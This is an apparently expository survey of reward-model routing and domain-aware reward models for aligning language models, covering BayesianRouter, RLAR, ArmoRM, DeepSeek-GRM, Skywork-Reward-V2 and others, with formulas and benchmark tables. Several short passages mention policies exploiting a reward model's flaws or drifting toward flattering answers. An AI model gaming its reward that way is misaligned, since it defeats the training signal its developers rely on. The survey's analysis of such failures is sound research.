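A batch of mixed prompts may need several reward models, and a router that starts with no knowledge wastes the early batches learning which model to choose. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, also found that LinUCB often settled on a single reward model after a few batches. Their method, BayesianRouter, chooses a reward model for each pair of answers and learns about the candidate models before fine-tuning starts.

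In the offline stage, they ran four reward models on 50,402 labelled pairs from HelpSteer3 and RM-Bench and recorded which models got each pair right. A language model with 135 million parameters encodes the prompt with each of the two answers, giving vectors $e$ and $e'$. The router combines them into $[e + e';\ |e - e'|]$, which is the same whichever answer comes first, and a small network turns the result into a vector $h$. Each reward model $n$ has a vector $E_n$ of its own. Whenever model $n$ was right about a pair and model $m$ was wrong, training reduces the loss

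$$-\log \sigma\big(h^\top E_n - h^\top E_m\big)$$

This is again the Bradley–Terry loss, but it compares reward models instead of answers. A second output predicts whether each model will be right, so the router also learns from pairs on which all four models agreed.

During fine-tuning, the router assumes that the payoff of model $n$ is $h^\top w_n$ plus noise. It does not know $w_n$ exactly, so it keeps a normal distribution over the possible values, with mean $\mu_n$ and covariance $\Sigma_n$. The mean starts at $E_n$, which is how the offline knowledge enters. For each pair, the router draws a random $w_n$ for every model and picks the model with the highest $h^\top w_n$, a method called Thompson sampling. After seeing the payoffs $r_i$ on the pairs given to model $n$, it updates that model's distribution:

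$$\Sigma_n' = \Big(\Sigma_n^{-1} + \tfrac{1}{s^2}\sum_i h_i h_i^\top\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mu_n' = \Sigma_n'\Big(\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n + \tfrac{1}{s^2}\sum_i r_i h_i\Big)$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the noise. Wu and Lu set it to 1 and the starting variance to 0.02. Suppose there is a single feature with $h = 1$ and two reward models with starting means of 0.6 and 0.5. Each draw has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the router picks the model with the lower mean about 31% of the time. If the model that started at 0.6 then has an average payoff of only 0.4 over 50 pairs, its mean drops to 0.5 and its variance to 0.01. The offline knowledge therefore counts for as much as 50 observations, and the router explores less at random as evidence accumulates.

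The table compares policies trained with DPO on preference pairs labelled in different ways. AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates against the starting policy, with GPT-4 as the judge. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Labels from | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model for that test | 61.86 | 74.53 | 57.03 |
| Random choice for each pair | 58.39 | 73.46 | 56.07 |
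| Majority vote of all four | 60.75 | 74.22 | 56.71 |
| LASeR | 60.50 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| BayesianRouter, offline stage only | 61.61 | 74.68 | 56.85 |
| BayesianRouter, online stage only | 60.99 | 74.37 | 56.64 |
| BayesianRouter | 63.23 | 75.66 | 57.39 |

The full method is the only one that beats the best single reward model on all three tests, and it also does so on two further chat benchmarks. The margins are small, at about 11 of 805 prompts on AlpacaEval 2 and 15 of 1,319 questions on GSM8K. Either lead could be chance, though that is less likely given that the method leads on all five benchmarks. A developer would also not know in advance which single model was best, and the best one differed between GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2.

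LASeR did worse in Wu and Lu's experiments than in its own paper, where it beat every reward model used alone. The two studies used different policies and reward models, and Wu and Lu trained for one pass through the prompts, whereas Nguyen and colleagues ran ten iterations. LASeR's router starts untrained, so it may have needed more training.

### Familiar and unfamiliar pairs

Wu and Lu tested the offline router separately on pairs with known labels. They kept only the pairs that at least one of the four reward models got right, so a perfect router would score 100%. On the HelpSteer3 test set, which resembles the router's training data, the router picked a model that was right 90.3% of the time. The best single model scored 81.4%, so the router closed almost half the gap to 100%. On RewardBench 2, the router scored 87.92% and the best single model 87.65%, a lead of 8 pairs out of 2,939,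 or about 2% of the gap.

The results by domain show how much the router missed.

| RewardBench 2 domain | Best model overall | Best model for the domain | Offline router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| Precise instructions | 68.4 | 70.9 | 65.6 |
| Mathematics | 81.2 | 90.1 | 86.8 |
| Safety | 96.0 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Staying on topic | 95.7 | 95.7 | 92.1 |
| Mean of the five | 85.1 | 87.7 | 85.1 |

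A fixed rule that sent each prompt to the best model for its domain would have beaten the learned router in four domains out of five, and by 2.6 points on average. In practice, developers would have to choose those models using other data, so the rule's advantage would be smaller. But where they know each prompt's domain and have a few hundred labelled pairs from that domain, testing the candidate models and using the best one looks safer than relying on a router trained on different data.

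### What the training loss can teach a router

Online learning is supposed to correct these mistakes, but the router never finds out whether a label was right. Its only signal is the policy's training loss. For a pair in which the reward model preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

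The margin $m$ measures how far training has already moved the policy towards the preferred answer. Suppose earlier labels have moved it towards a flattering answer and away from an honest one, with a margin of 1. A reward model that prefers the flattering answer gives a loss of 0.31, while one that correctly prefers the honest answer gives a loss of 1.31, so the router gives the correct model less credit. A low loss shows that a label agrees with what the policy has learned so far, which is good evidence that the label is correct only if most of the earlier labels were.

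The same weakness could favour reward models with preferences similar to the policy's. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their router may wrongly prefer a reward model built from the same language model as the policy. They also point out that each kind of prompt needs at least one sound candidate, since no router can choose well when all the candidates are bad.

To measure how informative the loss is, Wu and Lu replayed the RewardBench 2 pairs as if they were new training data and checked the labels each method produced. Choosing a reward model at random gave the right label for 84.5% of pairs. The router that learned only from the loss reached 85.7%, well below the best single model's 87.7%. Adding online learning to the offline router raised its accuracy from 87.9% to 88.2%, a gain of 9 pairs.

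Much of the trouble seems to be that some pairs are harder than others, whichever model labels them. In another version, Wu and Lu had all four models label every pair and gave credit when the chosen model's loss was no higher than the average of the four. This router reached 87.7% without any offline knowledge. The loss therefore holds useful information, but using it this way requires running every reward model, which routing was meant to avoid.

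A more truthful signal can give worse results. On the reasoning tests, where the correct answers are known, Nguyen and colleagues tried rewarding LASeR according to whether the preferred answer was correct and the rejected one wrong. The policy's average fell to 73.9%, more than two points below the usual version. This signal is zero whenever both answers are right or both are wrong, so it may have been zero too often to guide the choice of reward model.

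Both papers trained their policies with DPO or other losses that need only a ranking of the answers from a reward model. GRPO and RLOO compare the scores of a whole group of answers, so the router would have to send all of a prompt's answers to the same reward model. Choosing a reward model separately for each pair, as BayesianRouter does, can produce a cycle of preferences, because different models may judge different pairs.

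### Routing compared with voting and averaging

A vote among $N$ reward models takes $N$ evaluations per pair, while routing takes one, plus the router's own computation. In LASeR, the router added 1.3 seconds to a training step of about 36 seconds, and training took half as long as with averaged scores. Wu and Lu timed BayesianRouter with eight reward models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. It was slower than using the smallest model alone but much faster than using the largest alone or taking a vote. Routing saves less memory than computation because any of the models may be needed next. In Wu and Lu's test, the reward models occupied seven of the eight graphics processors, leaving one for the policy.

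In theory, voting should improve accuracy enough to justify running several models. Three models that are each right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent, would be right 89.6% of the time by majority vote. But real reward models often make the same mistakes, and a weak model's vote counts as much as a strong one's. On the HelpSteer3 test pairs, voting beat the best single model by 1.7 points, but on RewardBench 2 it was 2.0 points worse.

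Reward models also use different scales, so the one with the widest score gaps dominates an average. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, averaging the scores gave 73.7% on the reasoning tests, a point less than choosing a reward model at random. Keeping only the pairs on which the four reward models agreed most gave 75.4%, the best result after LASeR. Wu and Lu similarly gave less weight to pairs on which the models disagreed, and came within 0.3 points of the best single model on AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K. Several reward models may be more useful for detecting doubtful labels than for deciding what those labels should be.

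Ensembles are also meant to stop the policy from exploiting one model's flaws, but these experiments barely test this. A router offers less protection, because a policy can learn to exploit whichever model usually scores a given kind of prompt. Measuring how much this matters would require longer fine-tuning runs.

### Routers that need no list of domains

A language model can also route prompts by reading descriptions of the reward models. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a prompt, its answers and information about 50 published reward models, and asked it to pick the model most likely to judge the answers correctly. On about 400 items from RewardBench 2, the models it picked judged correctly 90.4% of the time. The best single model scored 87.2%, random choice 78.4% and a perfect selector 93.5%. Averaging the scores of the top two models gave 87.4%, the top ten 77.9%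 and all fifty 51.5%.

This selector closed about half the gap to perfection on a benchmark where Wu and Lu's small router closed almost none. It beat the best single model by only 13 items, but weaker selectors also did worse than GPT-5.1, which suggests that understanding the prompt and the descriptions helps. The method depends on those descriptions being accurate, and Feng and colleagues warn that they can be outdated or deliberately misleading.

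When no reward on its list suits a prompt, the full system, RLAR, can add one by searching the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a reward model or writing a program to check the answer. Feng and colleagues used RLAR with GRPO to train policies on mathematics, code, translation and chat. The table shows the average score over nine benchmarks.

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.8 | 29.1 |
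| One general reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B) | 23.5 | 29.3 |
| Fixed reward for each domain, chosen by people | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 as the judge of every answer | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

The general reward model looks worse than it was because the Qwen policy trained with it scored zero on GSM8K. The policy had begun to write its final answers in the format of another mathematics dataset, which the test did not accept. The fixed rewards are a fairer comparison. For Qwen, more than half of RLAR's lead over them comes from one programming test, on which it scored 23.3% against 8.5%. Feng and colleagues attribute this gain to the extra test cases that RLAR wrote, so it comes more from better checking than from better routing. Routing did contribute, though, since choosing at random from the same finished list lowered almost every score. RLAR also used 24 million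 tokens from a commercial model, compared with 120 million when GPT-5 judged everything.

Routing can depend on the reward model's uncertainty instead of the prompt's domain. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to compare two answers and estimate how far each pair lies from its training data. Pairs beyond a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before judging. On RM-Bench, sending 44% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%. Sending the same number at random gave 77.1%, and sending all of them gave 88.1%.

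Accuracy improved mainly in the domains that the small model judged poorly. It rose by 24 points in both mathematics and code, but by only 1.5 in safety, where it was already above 90%. The router found these weaknesses without domain labels. The effect on a policy was modest. When the router sent 18% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 during fine-tuning, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard was 29.8%, compared with 28.1% with the small model alone and 28.5% with random routing.

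A router can also select whether a single judge writes out its reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models judging with and without written reasoning. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and code. In safety and general knowledge, it used more tokens but helped little and sometimes made the verdicts worse. The paper's router, RACER, turns reasoning on for some pairs and off for others within a fixed budget.

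RACER is also designed to handle a change in the kind of pairs after training, the problem that BayesianRouter's offline stage ran into. It trains for the worst case among all distributions within a set KL divergence of the training data, in practice by giving more weight to examples that the router handles badly. If $\tau$ controls the strength of this reweighting, a pair that the router gets wrong counts $e^{1/\tau}$ times as much as one it gets right, or 2.7 times at $\tau = 1$. Zhang and colleagues report better accuracy at the same cost when the test data differ from the training data. But the reweighting can only change the proportions of examples already in the training set, so it offers no direct protection in a domain absent from that set.

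## Single reward models that take the domain into account

One reward model can apply several standards without a separate router if its input or structure determines which standard to use. The most direct way is to state the domain in words. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) did this in *InternLM2 Technical Report* for InternLM2, a family of language models from Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners. Like Meta with Llama 2, they faced a conflict between helpfulness and safety, but they thought that using several reward models, as Meta did, made training slower and more expensive. They trained a single reward model and gave it a different system prompt for each kind of preference.

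### InternLM2: naming the domain in the input

The reward model starts as a chat model that already follows instructions, so it should also be able to follow an instruction about how to judge. Cai and colleagues trained it on up to 2.4 million preference pairs covering dialogue, articles, poetry, summaries, code, mathematics and formatted output. When they later fine-tuned the policy, they put the matching system prompt in front of each question and answer before scoring, but did not show that prompt to the policy.

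They also changed the training loss. If $P$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded preference, each pair contributes

$$-\Big(1 - 2\max\big(0,\,P - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big)^{2}\,\log P$$

The squared factor is 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly, and it shrinks towards 0 as the model becomes confident of the right ranking. For the student's two replies to the professor, $P$ was 0.82, so the factor is 0.13 and the loss falls from 0.20 to 0.03. The factor stops a large number of easy pairs from dominating training. A second, much smaller term keeps every score between −5 and 5.

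The squared factor also changes what the score gaps mean. If 60% of labels favour an answer, this loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.63, whereas Bradley–Terry training would give 0.41. If 95% do, the loss is lowest at about 1.68 instead of 2.94. The second gap is therefore less than three times the first, compared with about seven times under Bradley–Terry, so domains where labellers agree have less of an advantage during fine-tuning. However, a gap no longer gives the share of people who would prefer the answer.

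Cai and colleagues tested the system prompts by training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the mixed data with and without them. The table gives pairwise accuracy.

| Test data | Without system prompts | With system prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful (base) | 73.3 | 75.1 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic Helpful (online) | 64.5 | 67.0 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 | 73.2 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI summaries | 68.3 | 75.4 | 7.1 |
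| Reddit replies (SHP) | 69.2 | 75.8 | 6.5 |
| Mathematics (PRM800K) | 72.1 | 77.2 | 5.1 |

Accuracy rose on all six, least on harmlessness and most on summaries. This is odd because other experiments found their clearest conflicts in harmlessness, and a request for a summary is easy to recognise without a system prompt. The system prompts may therefore have carried more information than the topic. If each one went with particular datasets, it also indicated whose labels the reward model was predicting, which is the kind of hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues described. Some of the gain might then disappear on pairs from a new source.

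The comparison does not include a wrong system prompt, but the example of cautious answers shows how much one could reduce accuracy. If a reward model relied entirely on the system prompt and was given the one for ordinary prompts, it would judge red-team prompts by the wrong standard, and its accuracy on them would drop from 90% to 10%. A model that also paid attention to the user's request would lose less. Developers could measure the loss with little effort by scoring the same held-out pairs under every system prompt. They also still need a way to choose the system prompt for each request, which is the same task a router performs.

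Fine-tuning the 20-billion-parameter policy with this reward model had mixed effects. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 8.0% to 21.8%, but its score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 48.7 to 42.2. These figures compare the policy before and after reinforcement learning, so they don't isolate the effect of the system prompts. When the policy found a way to exploit the reward model, adding just 20 to 100 preference pairs that illustrated the problem largely corrected it.

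### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the prompt

A reward model can also work out for itself which qualities matter for a prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, which scores each answer on 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness, safety and verbosity. A small network called a gate reads the prompt and assigns a weight to each objective. The final score is the weighted sum

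$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y)$$

where $r'_i$ is the answer's score on objective $i$, after a correction for length, and the weights $g_i(x)$ are never negative and add up to 1.

Suppose a cautious answer scores 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, and a direct one scores 0.3 and 0.8. On a red-team prompt, the gate might give safety a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2, so the cautious answer wins 0.76 to 0.40. On an ordinary prompt, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, it loses 0.27 to 0.75. Multiplying the weights by the scores builds in an interaction between properties of the prompt and the answer that a pooled reward model has to learn in training. But because no weight can be negative, the gate can ignore caution but never penalise it, so the direct answer can win only if another objective favours it.

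Training takes very little compute. Wang and colleagues started from an existing Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and left it unchanged. They fitted one linear layer to ratings from eight datasets, which didn't require a GPU, then trained the gate on preference pairs from ten datasets. Most of the 19 scores rose with length, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each, choosing the multiple that made its correlation with verbosity zero on one reference dataset. This correction holds on average, but the scores may still favour or penalise length within a single domain.

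The table compares ArmoRM with the reward model it started from, by category of the original RewardBench.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry starting model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| ArmoRM | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |

ArmoRM gained about 11 points in both hard chat and reasoning and lost 2.5 in ordinary chat. It is unclear how much of this came from the gate, since ArmoRM was also trained on ratings and preference pairs that may not have been in the training data of the table's first model. Another Llama-3 model of the same size, which takes both answers as input together and has no gate, reached 94.7% in reasoning. The frozen network also limits ArmoRM, because the gate can only reweight what that network already detects and can't add a new ability, such as checking a proof.

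### DMoERM: experts for tasks and for qualities

*DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) uses a router to sort prompts, nearly all of them Chinese, into five tasks: role-play, chitchat, text creation, objective knowledge questions, and subjective knowledge questions. Each task has its own reward model with several LoRA adapters, each trained to judge one quality. The role-play model has six, including adapters for empathy and conversational sense. A small network combines the adapters' internal representations into one score.

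Quan justified the router with an experiment on interference, using reward models with 1.8 billion parameters. Specialists in role-play, chitchat and text creation scored 56.7%, 54.3% and 58.1% on their own tasks. A model trained on all three datasets scored 52.0%, 51.5% and 54.8%. The pooled model had all the data that the specialists had, so the losses of 3 to 5 points look like interference. They are surprising, since these tasks seem to have compatible standards. But every score is so close to chance that the models had learned very little, and the losses may be due more to the models' small size than to the tasks.

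The adapters seem to have mattered more than the router. On role-play, accuracy was 56% after ordinary training on the task's preference pairs. Quan then had Ernie Bot, a commercial language model, label the same pairs separately for each of the six qualities, and kept only the labels that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. The adapters predicted these labels with 80% to 86% accuracy. After the final network learned to combine the adapters, accuracy on the overall preference reached 68%. The gain was entirely within one domain, and some of it probably came from Ernie Bot's knowledge.

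The full system beat the other trained reward models and GPT-4 by 6 to 8 points. A version without the outer router came second, still well ahead of the rest. Only that version counts as a single reward model, because the full system fine-tunes a complete network for each of the five tasks. Training one of those networks with its adapters took about 80 hours of GPU time, eight times as long as training a conventional reward model of the same size. MoRE, whose experts trained without any labels for tasks or qualities, had barely improved on pooling.

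Judging qualities separately helps people too. When Quan asked annotators to rate five qualities of a text before giving an overall preference, their agreement on that preference rose by 5 points, and the work took only about 10% longer.

### DogeRM: merging in mathematics or code

Reward models for mathematics often lack skill, and none of these designs supplies it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, borrowed the skill from another model. They took a general reward model and a language model fine-tuned on mathematics, both derived from LLaMA-2-7B, and averaged their weights:

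$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{maths}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reward}}$$

The layer that outputs the score comes from the reward model alone. Both models started from the same weights $\theta_0$, so the result can also be written as

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{maths}} - \theta_0) + (1-\lambda)\,(\theta_{\text{reward}} - \theta_0)$$

The main experiments set λ to 0.35, so the merged model combines 35% of the weight changes from training one parent on mathematics with 65% of the weight changes from training the other on preferences. Merging requires no further training, and the only mathematics preference pairs it needs are a small set for choosing λ.

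The table shows each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the share of GSM8K problems solved when that model picked the best of 16 answers. MetaMath and MAmmoTH are published mathematics models. Lin and colleagues trained the code model themselves.

| Reward model | Mathematics | Code | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before merging | 68.2 | 78.9 | 95.8 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 35.3 |
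| With MetaMath | 79.6 | 85.7 | 95.8 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 40.7 |
| With MAmmoTH | 85.2 | 84.1 | 96.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| With the code model | 71.8 | 84.3 | 96.1 | 45.6 | 43.9 | – |

Merging with MAmmoTH raised accuracy in mathematics by 17 points and helped with code. MetaMath improved the judging of code on this benchmark slightly more than the code model did, so merging may have transferred careful reasoning as much as knowledge of one subject. On a second benchmark, the code model helped more with code. Merging with both MAmmoTH and the code model kept the full gain in mathematics and most of the gain in code. With models based on Mistral, accuracy in mathematics rose from 55% to 85%, while accuracy in code fell by less than a point.

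The losses elsewhere were small, at up to 3 points in hard chat and 1 in safety. But the original reward model was already below 50% in both, so the experiment can't show whether merging would harm a model that starts out good at judging safety. Merging also changed the average score gap between better and worse answers. As λ grew, the gap first widened and then narrowed in mathematics, but only narrowed in code. This would change the relative influence of the two domains on a policy trained on the raw scores, though Lin and colleagues did not train one. They tested only 7-billion-parameter models, and the method requires both models to share an architecture.

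### DeepSeek-GRM: criteria written for each prompt

A generative reward model can write out its criteria before it scores an answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model that reads a prompt with its candidate answers and writes a list of principles for judging them. It then critiques the answers using those principles and scores each one from 1 to 10. Because the model writes principles for each prompt, nobody has to define the domains in advance or label the prompt with one.

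Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate judgments that had picked the right answer, and it also trained on a much larger set of general instruction data. The second stage used GRPO, with a reward of 1 when the model gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. The principles have no quality labels, so the model learns to write whichever ones lead to correct verdicts.

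Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry model from the same base model on all the compatible data. The table compares the models on four tests. One part of PPE uses people's actual choices, and the other uses answers that a program can check. For the last column, Liu and colleagues took up to 32 separate judgments, used another reward model to discard the half that looked least reliable, and summed the remaining scores.

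| Test | Bradley–Terry | DeepSeek-GRM without principles | DeepSeek-GRM | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 82.0 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| PPE, people's choices | 68.3 | 62.8 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| PPE, correct answers | 66.7 | 58.2 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 67.1 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Average | 68.6 | 67.5 | 69.9 | 72.8 |

Having the model write principles raised its scores on every test, by 1.6 to 4 points. But the Bradley–Terry model scored higher on both parts of PPE, even when the generative model used 32 judgments. Liu and colleagues conclude that generative models are less biased towards particular domains, but their advantage in this comparison comes from RewardBench and especially RMB. For judging correctness, they suggest that an ordinary reward model picks up hidden signs of good reasoning, while a generative one has to reason well enough to check the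 answer itself.

Good principles help more with some tasks than others. In a preliminary test, the untrained Gemma model judged 59.1% of hard chat pairs correctly without principles, 64.0% with principles it generated, and 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o that had already led to correct verdicts. On pairs that test precise instructions, the figures were 56.1%, 55.8% and 57.3%. A principle such as avoiding a certain letter helps little if the model can't reliably detect that letter. The GPT-4o principles also had an unfair advantage, because choosing them required the correct labels.

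This kind of training can also make a reward model fit some domains worse. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, when the KL penalty was too weak, the judge tended to collapse on a few kinds of test, such as chat in RewardBench and harmlessness in RMB, and became biased towards other domains. The strongest of the four penalties they tried was the most stable. Generative reward models are also much slower than ordinary ones of the same size, which matters when training a policy requires scoring millions of answers.

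### Mix-GRM: different reasoning for facts and taste

In *Beyond Length Scaling* (March 2026), Zhang and colleagues argue that domains need different ways of reasoning as well as different criteria. Their 8-billion-parameter judge, Mix-GRM, learned two ways of reasoning. It considers many criteria side by side when judging matters of preference. For matters of correctness, it first solves the problem itself, then judges the answers against its solution, using at most about three criteria.

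The training examples are rewritten versions of ordinary judgments. A broad judgment combines the criteria from several attempts to judge the same pair of responses, leaving out the rarest. A deep judgment adds a worked solution and uses it to revise each criticism. The model first learned from 9,000 of these examples, then trained with GRPO on 21,000 pairs, where it was rewarded only for the correct verdict. The table shows accuracy before and after GRPO, and includes control models trained on only one of the two kinds of rewritten judgment or on the ordinary judgments.

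| Reasoning in training | Preference, before | Preference, after | Correctness, before | Correctness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 68.9 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Broad only | 69.3 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 71.5 |
| Deep only | 65.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| Both | 70.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 78.7 |

Before reinforcement learning, each style helped in its own domain and hurt in the other. Afterwards, the broad judge was still 5 points worse than the ordinary one on correctness, but the deep judge now matched the broad one on preference. Solving the problem first therefore seems a reasonable default, and learning both styles adds another 1 to 1.6 points.

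Mix-GRM receives no domain label at test time. It used the style that suited the domain 73% of the time after the first stage and 95% after the second, although style was not part of the reward. This is good evidence that a single model can learn to recognise which standard applies when correct verdicts depend on it. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a sharp division between styles may hurt performance on mixed tasks, such as a research report that needs both sound logic and good writing.

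The benefit to a policy was small. Zhang and colleagues had several judges label preference pairs, then used DPO to train a policy on each judge's labels. The policy trained on Mix-GRM's labels averaged 12.1 on instruction following and 46.4 in mathematics. The policy trained on labels from FARE-8B, which scored almost 4 points lower overall as a judge, averaged 12.0 and 45.8.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: one pooled model with better labels

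Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made a strong case in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that pooling mostly requires better data, whereas all of these designs assume it requires changes to the model's structure or way of judging. They trained ordinary Bradley–Terry models on 26 million preference pairs, with no gate, experts or written criteria. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 85.8, compared with 67.4 for ArmoRM and 67.1 for a 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model. Even the smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9.

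The pairs came from a pool of 40 million in public datasets, and most of the work went into checking their labels. For each pair, a language model first described the task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should do. Annotators then judged a small share of the pairs using search engines, language models and code execution. Other language models labelled about a million more, given similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

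This process concentrated on the reward model's weaknesses. After each round, Liu and colleagues tested the current model on the human-labelled pairs. For every pair it ranked wrongly, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For a pair it ranked correctly with probability $p$, they retrieved $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so they added only one when the model was confident and correct. A domain that the model judged badly would therefore receive more data. In a final stage without people, the reward model and the language models checked the remaining millions of pairs.

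In an earlier version of the experiment, a model trained with 12 million additional unchecked pairs did no better than one trained only on the small starting set. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The results also depended on what annotators had to work with. The average score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when people relabelled the pairs after seeing only the conversation and the two answers. It reached 72.1 when they also had the description of what a good answer should do, and 74.2 with the full procedure, which included outside tools.

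These descriptions make the labels reflect the domain's standard. The finished reward model does not receive the descriptions as input, but it learns from pairs that someone has judged by criteria suited to the prompt. Liu and colleagues also raised their model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6 by adding discarded pairs with the labels reversed. They did not examine those pairs closely, but the result suggests that many of the original labels were wrong or reflected a conflicting standard.

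Results by domain on RewardBench 2 support the case for pooling.

| Reward model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| V2, Llama 1B | 60.9 | 45.6 | 59.6 | 87.3 | 89.3 |
| V2, Llama 3B | 76.2 | 45.6 | 69.4 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| V2, Llama 8B | 84.6 | 66.2 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
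| V2, Qwen3 8B | 79.8 | 49.1 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama version beat its predecessor of the same size in all five domains, by 15 to 24 points in the three weakest. On RMB's harder test, where the model must rank the best answer above several others, it scored 82.3% on helpfulness and 82.8% on harmlessness, compared with 60.5% and 56.8% for an updated version of the 2024 model. Gains of more than 20 points on both would be unlikely if the two standards seriously conflicted for a model of this size.

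The training data does not explain all the results, though. The Qwen version was trained on the same pairs and is about the same size, but it scored 17 points lower than the Llama version on precise instructions. On JudgeBench, the Llama version beat o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, by 9 points on knowledge and 2 on mathematics, but lost by 14 on reasoning and 21 on code. A model that outputs a score without working through the problem seems to be at a disadvantage on reasoning and code, and a specialist model of the same kind would have the same disadvantage.

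RMGAP tests more directly whether a pooled model adapts its standard to the prompt. The best model on it, the Qwen version of Skywork-Reward-V2, scored only 70%. A reward model trained on careful labels can learn the usual standard for each domain and still be poor at following a standard that one user asks for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single model may not capture conflicting preferences and that their strict annotation rules may leave out minority views. Their filtering keeps pairs that agree with the annotators' judgments, which removes some of these conflicts from the training data.

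These comparisons cover only general reward models. A specialist trained only on the checked pairs from mathematics or code might still do better in its own domain, but it would have much less room for improvement than specialists had in earlier studies, where the pooled models were weaker.
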